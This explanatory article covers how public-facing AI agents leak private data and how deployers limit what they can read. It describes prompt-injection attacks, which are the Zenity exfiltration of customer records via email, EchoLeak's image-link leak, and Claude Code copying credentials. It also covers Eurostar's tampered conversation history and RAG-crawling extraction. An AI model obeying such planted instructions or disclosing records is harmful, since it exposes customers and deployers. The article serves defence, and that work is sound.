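# Limiting what public-facing AI agents can read and reveal

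## What an agent that talks to the public can read and give away

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the steps and calls tools such as a database lookup or an email sender. Companies and individuals now let agents answer strangers by chat, email and web form. Whoever sets up the agent, the deployer, is also responsible for it. According to Fast Company, a Canadian tribunal ruled in early 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for every statement on its website, after its chatbot told a customer about a discount that did not exist. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

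A customer-service agent is of little use unless it can read information that the public cannot. Microsoft describes one such agent, Mia, at the retailer mobilezone. Mia draws product data, help articles and service information from the company's customer-service and finance systems. Suppose a furniture shop has 50,000 customers and an agent that sends 10,000 replies a day about products, deliveries and refunds. To write them, the agent can search the catalogue, the help pages and a database of orders with names, addresses and payments. A mistake that occurs in one of every 10,000 replies would happen about once a day.

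### From message to reply

When a customer of the shop asks about a late sofa, the agent's software assembles one long text for the model. It contains the system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instructions (be polite, offer refunds only within thirty days), then a list of the tools the model may call, the conversation so far, and the new message. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes.

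The model either writes an answer or requests a tool call, such as looking up an order. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer. Bolin (2026) describes these steps for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and says the same loop is the core of every agent.

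Very little drops out of the context during a conversation. Bolin explains that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the customer's next message is sent with all the earlier messages and tool results, until the text grows too long and the software condenses it. The reply about the sofa may need only a delivery date, but the model writes it with the customer's home address, the courier's notes and the refund rules also in the context, and any of these can end up in the reply. The agent can also give away anything else its tools would return, because the model can always request another lookup.

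An agent's model reads a plain-language description of each tool to determine when and how to call it, and an outside supplier may have written that description. Microsoft (2026) advises deployers to review a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt, since both steer the model in the same way.

### Text that the model takes for an instruction

The shop's instructions and the customer's message both reach the model as text. An outsider can therefore write something that the model follows as if it came from the shop. Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022.

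IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* follows the US standards institute NIST in distinguishing direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct kind, the user types the malicious prompt into the conversation. In late 2023, for example, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told the sales bot to agree with everything he said, and it committed to selling him a $76,000 car for one dollar. Fast Company, which recounts the case, warns that some popular stories like it are probably fake, including claims that the McDonald's and Chipotle bots would write computer code for anyone who asked.

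In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the agent will later read, and never talks to the agent himself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV for the recruiter's model to approve him. At the furniture shop, the hidden instruction could be in a product review or a supplier's data sheet.

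An attacker who injects text directly into a conversation with the agent can read any leaked data in its reply. If he plants the text in a product review instead, the reply goes to an innocent customer, and he has to get the data out by some other route. Agents that answer email combine the two cases, because an email is both a message from a user and a document from an unknown source, and its sender usually gets the reply.

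Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases that use SQL, the standard query language, had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types part of a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by setting the structure of the query before adding the visitor's input, so that the database treats the input only as data.

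This remedy does not carry over to language models. A database can separate commands from content because it has a parser and a formal grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", the word or piece of a word that the model predicts from all the text so far.

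Developers label each part of the context as coming from the deployer, the user or a tool, and train models to give some labels more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect a model's processing. They built probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which label the model is treating a piece of text as having. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five labels, so that the probes could learn only from the label. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If labels governed the model's processing, the probes' "user" reading should have fallen to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88% because how the text sounded mattered far more than its label.

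The probe readings also predicted whether an attack would succeed. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command the same and varying only the framing around it. The attempts with the lowest "user" readings succeeded 2% of the time, while those with the highest succeeded 70% of the time. The probe results come from four models of modest size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so they may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Plainly worded planted commands now mostly fail. In another of the group's tests, all but one of the models ignored them at least 98% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on familiar attacks, which would mean that unfamiliar ones could still succeed. That explanation fits their data, though it is harder to prove than the 76% to 88% figures.

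Researchers disagree about whether the gap can ever be closed. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in the same way internally and nothing else keeps them apart. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only a guarantee, and failure rates could still be very low. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics.

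David C concludes that a deployer should assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool that the agent can call. If the furniture shop's lookup accepts any order number, the shop should plan as though a stranger could look up all 50,000 customers.

### What can leak, and by which routes

Most obviously, an agent can leak customer records, including names, addresses, orders and sometimes payment details. The security firm Tenable got a test agent to disclose several customers' records with credit card information. Internal documents can leak as well. The furniture shop may have given its agent a staff handbook that includes the largest refund an employee can grant without asking a manager, and a customer who knows the figure could ask for exactly that much. The agent can also reveal other people's conversations, which are stored in old support tickets or its own notes.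 These often contain details that an order database wouldn't, such as an illness that delayed a return.

The remaining kind is operational details about how the agent is run: its instructions, tools, data sources, internal names, addresses and credentials. These can look harmless compared with a customer's address, but an attacker can use them to work out what to ask for. SC Media reports that OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second on its 2026 list for language-model applications. The same list has a separate, lower entry for exposure of hidden context.

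An agent can leak private data even when no one is attacking it. If the shop's lookup searches by surname and returns two customers' orders, the model may give one customer the other's delivery address.

Data can leak through the agent's reply, which is the most obvious route and the only one a customer sees, or through a tool call. Microsoft describes an attack pattern in which a finance team's agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. Someone at the service hides instructions in the tool's description. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its request to the service. The analyst gets a normal answer, and the agent had permission to take each step.

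Links and images are a third route. When a chat window or mail program displays a picture, it fetches the picture from a web address, and any data written into that address reaches whoever owns the server. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* describes how another firm, Aim Security, used this against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim having to click on anything. An outsider's email sat in the victim's mailbox until the victim asked Copilot about earnings reports. Copilot then retrieved the email along with company data and put the data into an image address.

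Some agents also keep a memory that outlasts the conversation. If the model stores a detail from one customer's chat there, the software may later load it into another customer's context. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, also count memory as a route for attack, because text that an attacker plants there can keep distorting the agent's decisions. They reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with attacks on the agent's input, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% dealt with tool misuse and similar failures when the agent acts.

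### The Copilot Studio demonstration

In 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed how these pieces work together. It started from an October 2024 video in which Microsoft presented a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. The agent watched an inbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to the right consultant. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica with a file listing which employee handled each account, a tool that fetched records from a Salesforce customer database, and a tool that sent email. Any email to the inbox triggered the replica, whoever sent it.

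To find out what the agent had access to, the researchers first sent it an email with injected instructions, and it emailed back the names of its data sources. When they sent a slightly altered version, it replied with a list of its tools, including an internal search tool that belonged to Copilot Studio itself.

Once they knew the file's name, they wrote again and received the whole file. They used the name of the database tool to obtain dozens of full customer records, as many as fit into one email. No employee took part. According to Zenity Labs, the later requests worked because operational details from the opening emails made them specific enough.

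Zenity attacked its own replica of McKinsey's agent, and the real agent may have had protections that the video did not show. The stolen file had about ten rows, though Zenity claims the method could extract about a hundred at a time. Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025, Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, and the emails no longer work. Microsoft took the flaw seriously, rating it critical and paying a bounty of $8,000. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), whose author claims to be instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, still calls this one sobering.

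It is less clear how much the fix solved. Microsoft gave no details, and Zenity inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. Zenity expects other wordings to get past it. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents are open to similar attacks. Zenity has a commercial interest in that figure, so it deserves some caution. Whatever the true number, the replica had a clear design fault. The agent needed only one customer's record to forward that customer's request, but its tool would fetch dozens for anyone who wrote in.

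### Five places to put one's trust

A deployer could have broken that chain at several points, and people who build and study agents disagree about which one to rely on. Some would keep private data out of the agent's reach, behind a separate database and narrow permissions, so that a successful attacker finds little to take. Others would go further and let the agent answer only from a fixed collection of documents that the deployer has approved for the public. Those who trust a pre-send check would leave the agent's access unchanged and have a program or second model examine each drafted reply, then pass, edit, block or escalate it. Supporters of information-flow control want to label data by its source and permitted readers, and to enforce the labels wherever the data goes. Others expect strangers to obtain the agent's instructions sooner or later, so they would leave out anything that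 could do harm if it became public.

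## The case for keeping private data out of reach

The main argument for restricting an agent's access, rather than inspecting its replies, is that an agent cannot reveal what it cannot read, no matter who is writing to it or why. If the furniture shop's agent has no access to home addresses, then a dishonest customer, a planted product review or a mistake by the model cannot make it reveal one.

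Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, applies this reasoning to the agents the company builds on its Claude models. Anthropic separates the environment an agent runs in from the model the agent consults. The environment consists of ordinary computing limits on the files, networks and databases that the agent's software can open. These limits work the same way every time, whereas training and system prompts change only what a model tends to do. The engineers therefore design the environment before they steer the model.

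Anthropic's figures for the model alone come from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt. With 100 attempts, each adapted based on the earlier ones, the success rate rose to around 5–6%. The higher figure is closer to a shop's actual risk, because a stranger can write to its chat window many times. Anthropic calls these defences strong, which is true for a single attempt. Both figures cover one model on one benchmark, and Anthropic has an interest in their being low.

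Some attacks give a model no reason to refuse. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked him to run it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to copy the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the agent's legitimate user, filters had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate.

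Human supervision was not a reliable safeguard either. Claude Code originally prompted users to approve each risky step, and they approved about 93% of the requests, becoming less attentive as they saw more of them. The furniture shop sends 10,000 replies a day, too many for its staff to approve one by one.

### Why the private data has to go

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can make an agent with all three fetch the private data and send it to him. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. In later blog posts, Willison (2025) argues that the only reliable protection is to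 remove one of the three capabilities, and that the ability to send information out is generally the easiest to remove.

That last piece of advice suits a private assistant better than a public one. A customer-service agent has to read strangers' messages and reply to them. The shop can block other ways of sending data out, such as image links, but the agent can't do its job without replying. Private data is therefore the only one of the three that the shop can remove completely.

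Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

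One of Meta's examples is a public-facing travel assistant that reads the open web and also has access to the user's private details. Meta requires a person to confirm every booking or payment, and lets the assistant open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has composed itself. The assistant can still discuss the user's own trip with them, because showing users their own bookings isn't data theft.

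An agent may read private data as long as the data belongs to the person it is talking to. David C relays a short version of this principle from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent answering a logged-in customer could then see what that customer may see, while an agent reading email from an unknown sender could see only public data.

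David C bases his argument for such limits on an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on his behalf. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks no comparable fix exists for them. He therefore wants safeguards that do not depend on a model at all. If a deployer cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

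OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, meaning everything it can read, do or contact, from its effective blast radius, the harm still possible once the controls are working. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read sensitive records and could still disclose them through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it sends.

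### A smaller database

The furniture shop's main database holds names, addresses, payments, orders and couriers' notes for 50,000 customers. To answer most questions about deliveries and refunds, the agent needs an order number, a customer number, the product, the order's status, the delivery date and the last day for a refund. The shop can set up an isolated database with those six columns and a job that refreshes them every few minutes. The agent's software gets only this database's address and password, and the network has no route from it to the main one.

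The agent's database contains no payment records, so no prompt can extract one. But its data lags slightly, so a customer who has just moved his delivery may be told the old date. Somebody at the shop also has to keep the list of columns short as colleagues ask for additions.

Free-text columns, such as couriers' notes, call for particular caution. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, by Trend Micro's Sean Park, describes an attack through a field that customers fill in themselves, such as delivery instructions. An attacker writes a command in the field. When an employee later asks an agent to summarise the customer's purchases, the agent reads the command with the rest of the record and follows it, emailing a phishing message to the employee's colleagues. Leaving such columns out of the data the agent can read protects private remarks and closes a route for attackers.

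The agent's copy should also be read-only, so that the agent can read rows but cannot add, change or delete them. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to its live systems. If an agent can write to the database, an attacker can have it copy private data into a support ticket that he can read. The database company Supabase recommends read-only mode to prevent unintended changes, and Willison points out that it also blocks this route for stealing data. But read-only mode does not reduce the number of records the agent can see, and Willison still sees enormous risk in giving an agent read access to a whole database.

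A shop that does not want to maintain a second database can use a view, which is a stored query that looks like a table. The shop defines a view with the same six columns and gives the agent's account permission to read it but not the table behind it. The view is always up to date, but the addresses and payments stay on the same server, so one wrongly granted permission can expose them, whereas a separate database would not contain them.

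### One customer's rows

Even with six columns, the agent can still look up every customer's orders. Row-level security, a database rule that determines row by row what a given connection may see, can reduce this to the orders of the customer in the conversation. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database system, the shop's rule could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

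CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO shop_agent
  USING (customer_id::text = current_setting('app.customer_id', true));
```

The first command turns on row security. The second lets the agent's account, `shop_agent`, see a row only if the row's customer number matches the one the shop's software has attached to the connection. If customer 4182 is logged in and an attacker gets the agent to request every order in the table, the database returns only customer 4182's orders.

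PostgreSQL's documentation explains that the database evaluates such a rule as part of each query, so the agent has no separate step to skip. If the software forgets to attach a customer number, the comparison matches nothing and the agent gets no rows. Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)* shows a similar rule that substitutes 0 for a missing customer number, which is safe as long as no real customer has that number. Once row security is on, forgetting to write a rule doesn't expose data either. In an example from Arenadata's *Row security policies*, a user queries a table that has no rule and gets zero rows.

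However, some accounts bypass row security in PostgreSQL. Superusers, which have unlimited rights, always do, and so do accounts with a special bypass attribute. A table's owner also bypasses it unless he has chosen to be subject to it. The agent therefore needs a separate account that owns nothing, and a deployer who connects it with an administrator's credentials gets no protection. Views can also expose protected rows, because PostgreSQL by default reads the table behind a view with the rights of the view's owner, who may be exempt.

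The rule also depends on having the right customer number, which must come from the verified login and never from the model. When the customer signs in, the shop's web server checks his password and records his number in a session. Before any lookup, the agent's software attaches the number from the session to the connection. If the customer types that he is customer 977, the model may repeat the claim, but the connection still carries his real number, 4182. If the model supplied the number, anyone could read customer 977's orders by claiming to be him, and the row-level rule would allow it.

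Email has no such login, and a sender can forge the address in the "from" line. An agent that handles email can answer general questions and reply to the rest with a link to the sign-in page.

### Fixed lookups

The rule above has a weakness if the model writes its own database commands. PostgreSQL lets any account change a setting such as `app.customer_id`, so an attacker could get the model to change the number and then read the orders.

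One solution is to put the customer number where the model cannot alter it. Tinybird, a database company, does this with a cryptographically signed token containing the number. Its server checks the signature and uses the number to filter every query. In the company's worked example, an attacker tricks the model into requesting the entire table of users, but the server returns only the attacker's own row. Tinybird is promoting its own product, but other systems can use signed tokens in the same way.

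The other solution is to stop the model from writing commands. With a fixed lookup, a developer writes the database query in advance and leaves a blank for a value such as an order number. The model can choose the lookup and fill in the blank, but it cannot name another table or change a setting. This is the remedy for SQL injection. A customer can still manipulate the model, but the fixed lookup limits what the model can do to the database.

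Park tested whether prompts alone could stop an agent from revealing restricted data. He built an agent called Pandora that translated users' questions into database queries, ran them and summarised the results. He connected it to a sample database containing both customers' own information and restricted tables, and only the prompts told the model to keep users away from the restricted tables. Park first worked out the name of the employee table by questioning the agent. A direct request for employee records then failed, but he got them when he surrounded the request with invented context. He tested an agent of his own and gives no success rate, so the test shows that such restrictions can fail, but not how often.

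Fixed lookups work only for questions that someone anticipated, so a customer who asks which of his last five orders arrived late may not get an answer. But they also slow down mass theft and make it easier to notice. If each lookup returns one order, an attacker who isn't restricted by a row-level rule would need at least 50,000 lookups to cover all the shop's customers, which is five times the number of replies the agent sends in a day. David C advises deployers to watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine his approach. Hundreds of lookups for order numbers that don't exist would be a clear sign of an attack.

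### Keys that the agent never holds

The agent's software needs a password or key to connect to the database. If the key is in the context or in a file the agent can open, an attacker can get the agent to reveal it, then connect to the database directly and bypass the agent's fixed lookups. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running a proxy, a relay program, outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without a key. The proxy checks that the destination is on an approved list, adds the key and forwards the request. A developer can also give the agent a tool that passes each request to an outside service, which connects with its own key. Both designs store the key in one place, and the proxy can log every request.

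This protects the key from theft, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use the key for any request that the proxy accepts, so the shop also needs the row-level rule and the fixed lookups.

OpenAI recommends giving agents short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular task and system, rather than long-lived or shared ones. Anthropic has built something similar into Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. For each session, Anthropic gives that machine a separate token with fewer rights than the user's credentials. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's access.

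The furniture shop could issue a token when customer 4182 opens a chat. The token might permit order lookups for that customer only and expire after fifteen minutes. A thief who obtained it could read one person's delivery dates until it expired. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel a token that another service has already received, so the shop has to be able to cancel the token as well as stop the agent.

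### Counting the worst case

These measures are easier to compare if the shop assumes, as David C recommends, that an attacker can use all the agent's tools at will. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 customers have an order on its way or still within the refund period.

| What the agent can reach | Customers exposed in one conversation | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The full database | 50,000 | Names, addresses, payments, notes and all orders |
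| A copy with six columns | 50,000 | Customer and order numbers, products, status and dates |
| The same copy, current orders only | 5,000 | The same, for current orders |
| The same copy with a per-customer rule | 1 | His own orders |
| No customer data | 0 | Nothing about any customer |

The expected loss from an attack is the chance of getting past the model multiplied by the number of customers whose records the model can read. If a patient attacker had a 5% chance of getting past the model, roughly as on Anthropic's benchmark, the shop whose agent has full access would lose an average of 2,500 customers' records per attacker. That figure is only an illustration, because the benchmark did not test furniture shops. With the per-customer rule, the attacker would obtain only his own orders, even if his chance of getting past the model were 50%. This is why the rule's supporters trust it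 more than any improvement to the model.

The figure of one customer assumes that the attacker logs in himself. If he plants his instructions in a product review instead, the agent will read them while it is talking to honest customers, each with access to his own orders. If 300 people a day ask about that product, the attacker could collect 300 customers' orders a day, provided he can get the data out. The per-customer rule therefore still needs egress control, which limits the outside addresses the agent's software can send data to. Even then, data can escape through an approved address, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork.

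### Eurostar's chatbot

The train operator Eurostar had a chatbot with weak safeguards, but the company said the chatbot had no access to private data. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined it in 2025 under Eurostar's published policy for reporting flaws. Willing (2025) quotes his findings at length in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*.

Each time a customer sent a message, the browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server, but the server checked only the latest message. Donald could therefore alter earlier messages in his own browser, then send a harmless new one that passed the check. The model treated the altered messages as part of a trusted conversation, and he used this to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also found that the chat window displayed whatever web code the model produced, and that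 the server accepted invented identifiers for conversations and messages.

Donald wrote that the prompt injection "did not expose other users' data". A Eurostar spokesperson told the newspaper City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that no sensitive customer data was at risk, and that all such data was behind a customer login. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* also quotes Pen Test Partners as saying that it did not try to reach other people's conversations or personal data. Eurostar's statement is therefore the only evidence that the chatbot had no connection to other systems, although nothing the researchers published contradicts it.

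In Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent, an outsider who got control of the model obtained dozens of full customer records. Donald also got control of the model behind Eurostar's chatbot, but obtained its instructions instead. One would expect this difference if Eurostar's chatbot had no access to customer data.

Isolation did not address every flaw. Donald thought an attacker might combine the web code with the unchecked identifiers to run a harmful script in another customer's chat, though he did not test the complete attack. Such a script would run in the customer's browser, where limits on the agent's database have no effect. He also warned of "the bigger risk" once the chatbot could handle personal data or account details. According to Willing, Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald wrote that he did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

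### What an isolated agent can still do

The obvious objection is that an agent with so little access is hardly worth having. *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, a blog post, argues that people do not yet appreciate how much Willison's three conditions restrict the uses of agents. According to The Record, a security news site, the person behind the proposal David C found on social media conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. For example, an employee who finds the official agent useless may paste a customer's file into another chatbot.

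How much the furniture shop would lose depends on how far it restricts the agent's access. If the agent could read only one customer's rows, it could no longer handle tasks that involve several customers at once, such as finding a person by surname, merging duplicate accounts or checking whether other buyers reported the same broken leg. These are mostly jobs for staff. The shop could give them a separate internal agent with wider access, which would satisfy Meta's rule as long as that agent never read text from strangers. That condition is hard to meet because customers' complaints contain so much of it.

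With access to one customer's orders, the agent can do most of what the customer could do on his account page. It can tell him when the sofa will arrive and whether he is still in time for a refund, and it can find an invoice if the shop adds invoices to the copy. Requesting the refund means writing to a database, so the shop would add one fixed action that takes an order number. Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and is less than thirty days old. If an attacker talked the model into promising a refund after sixty days, the code would still reject his request, although the shop might have to honour the promise, as Air Canada did.

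Customers who cannot log in lose more. A guest who bought without an account, or a daughter asking about her father's wardrobe, has no verified identity for the row-level rule to use. The shop could let them look up one order's status and delivery date by order number, provided the numbers are too long and random to guess. Anyone who found a discarded receipt could see the same details. The shop may accept that risk, but it would have an employee handle any request to change the delivery address.

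An agent with no customer data can still compare two sofas, give the opening hours, and explain the delivery charges and returns policy. Eurostar's chatbot worked at this level, handling general enquiries. For questions about a particular order, the agent would have to send a link to the account page. Everything it reads could come from documents the shop has already approved for the public.

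## The case for answering only from approved documents

Some deployers would give a public agent no private data. The agent gets a retrieval-only knowledge base, a collection of documents that it can search but not change, and the deployer includes only documents fit to publish on the company's website. An attacker who takes complete control of the model could then make it recite the whole collection, but would learn only information the company would be willing to publish.

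Some researchers who build defences for document collections accept part of this argument. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to stop attackers from copying a collection, but they also advise companies never to put highly confidential material, such as trade-secret algorithms, into one. They aim only to prevent wholesale copying, because an agent has to disclose some of what it reads to answer questions.

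### How retrieval works

A company's documents are usually too long to put into the context for every question, so the agent's software picks out a few relevant pieces. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Before any customer writes, the software splits each document into passages, often with some overlap so that a sentence near a boundary appears in both. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors, even if they use different words.

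When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, d, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The lower part divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts. With lists of just two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score zero. The software adds the few highest-scoring passages to the context with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

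### A question about a sofa

A customer of the furniture shop writes that he has had his sofa for five weeks, finds it too big and wants to send it back. The shop's software retrieves three passages per question. Its collection should contain only public documents, but someone in the office has uploaded the staff's refund guide beside the public returns policy. The best matches might look like this:

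| Passage | Document | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Managers may accept returns for up to 45 days if a customer complains | Staff refund guide | 0.83 |
| Customers may return furniture within 30 days of delivery | Public returns policy | 0.79 |
| Staff may refund up to $200 without asking a manager | Staff refund guide | 0.74 |
| We collect large items for a fee of $60 | Public returns policy | 0.71 |
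| How to measure a room before buying a sofa | Public buying guide | 0.58 |

With the staff guide included, two of the three passages in the model's context are internal, and a helpful model may well tell the customer that a manager can make an exception if he complains. If the guide had been left out, the model would have received the three public passages and told him that he was too late. Nobody attacked the agent; the staff guide ranked first because it deals with his situation, and the similarity score measures what a passage is about, not who may read it.

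### Filtering before the model reads

The shop could label each document as public or internal and have the software search only the public ones. This filter has to run before the passages reach the model. If the shop instead tells the model not to reveal internal passages, they are still in the context, and the shop is relying on the model to follow that instruction.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction as one of four defences against six attacks. It reduced leaks from most of the attacks that openly demanded the text. It was less effective against IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions, because these questions rarely prompted the model to refuse.

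The software should also filter out internal passages before it ranks the matches. If it chose the three best matches for the sofa question and then dropped the internal ones, the model would get a single passage, without the collection fee. The software also has to copy each document's label to every passage it extracts, because a passage from page seven of a guide won't include the "staff only" printed on the cover.

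Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, that files usually come without access rules, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. They also warn that an attacker can reconstruct text from its vectors, and that similarity scores can reveal whether a document is present. A shop that keeps internal documents in the same index therefore has to protect the vectors as carefully as the files and should never show customers the scores.

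Those who take the strict view would keep public and private documents apart, because a filter lets through any private document wrongly labelled public. Even with a separate public collection, the mistake in the sofa example could still happen, because an employee can upload a file to the wrong place. The shop can guard against this by banning uploads and having a scheduled job build the collection from its website without logging in. The collection would then contain only pages that a stranger could also fetch. It would not have included the account list in Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent.

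### Who may add a document

An agent that only answers questions does not need to add, edit or delete documents. Strangers should not be able to make these changes through the agent or any form that adds to the collection.

Park describes how an attacker can plant text if an agent can also draw on unapproved material. The attacker submits a comment or feedback form with a title close to a common customer question. The system stores the entry, computes a vector for its title and adds it to the index. When a later customer asks a similar question, the software retrieves the planted text and the model reads it, including any instructions. The entry stays in the index, so one submission can affect many customers. Park shows the mechanism but does not measure how often it works. He recommends cleaning the input, detecting malicious intent and strictly controlling access.

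With a read-only collection built from the shop's own pages, the attacker would first have to get his text onto one of those pages. Product reviews give him an easy way to do that, so the collection should exclude them. Suppliers' data sheets are harder to exclude because they contain the measurements customers ask about. An employee who approves a data sheet should read the text the software extracts from the file, since white lettering on a white background may not be visible on the printed page.

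This agent has no customer records, so a planted document cannot make it reveal any. Such a document can still make the agent give a false refund period or send customers to a fraudulent payment page.

### Rebuilding a collection from ordinary questions

A deployer who is unsure about a document might include it and hope that nobody asks the right question. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2026) tests how much a patient stranger can find out. Its example is a paid support agent that draws on private tickets and engineers' notes. The paper's program, RAGCrawler, keeps a map of what the agent has revealed, such as which faults exist and which repairs belong to them. If two faults on the map have a known repair and another has none, the program asks about the missing repair. A language model phrases the question, and the program discards it if it is too similar to an earlier one.

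The researchers built four collections of 1,000 documents each, drawn from medical and scientific papers, health information and exchanges between patients and doctors. RAGCrawler asked 1,000 questions per collection and reached 66.8% of the documents on average and 84.4% in the best case. The strongest earlier attack they tested, IKEA, reached 46.1%. Running the attacker's own model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per collection, not counting any fees for using the agent. An extra 1,000 questions spread over a week would be hard to notice among the furniture shop's usual messages.

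In these figures, the program has "reached" a document if the agent's software retrieved it for a question and the model did not refuse to answer, so the attacker may have learned only a little of what it contained. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) ran RAGCrawler on five test systems. It reached between 38.4% and 84.1% of the documents but recovered at most 1% of them in anything close to the original wording. That is somewhat reassuring for a publisher worried about copied text, but not for the furniture shop, because a paraphrase of its $200 limit reveals as much as the original sentence.

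Yao and colleagues also tested some common safeguards. Many companies have a model rewrite each question before the search, to clarify it and remove hidden commands. On the system where the researchers tried this, average coverage rose from 69.0% to 74.1%, because clearer questions found more documents. A model that looked for malicious intent flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions, because each question looks harmless and the pattern is visible only across the whole series. Yao and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring sequences of questions, though they have not tested this.

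Retrieving fewer documents per question slowed the attack. On a collection of COVID-19 research, RAGCrawler reached about 28% of the documents when the software retrieved five per question and more than 60% when the software retrieved twenty.

### Demanding the text outright

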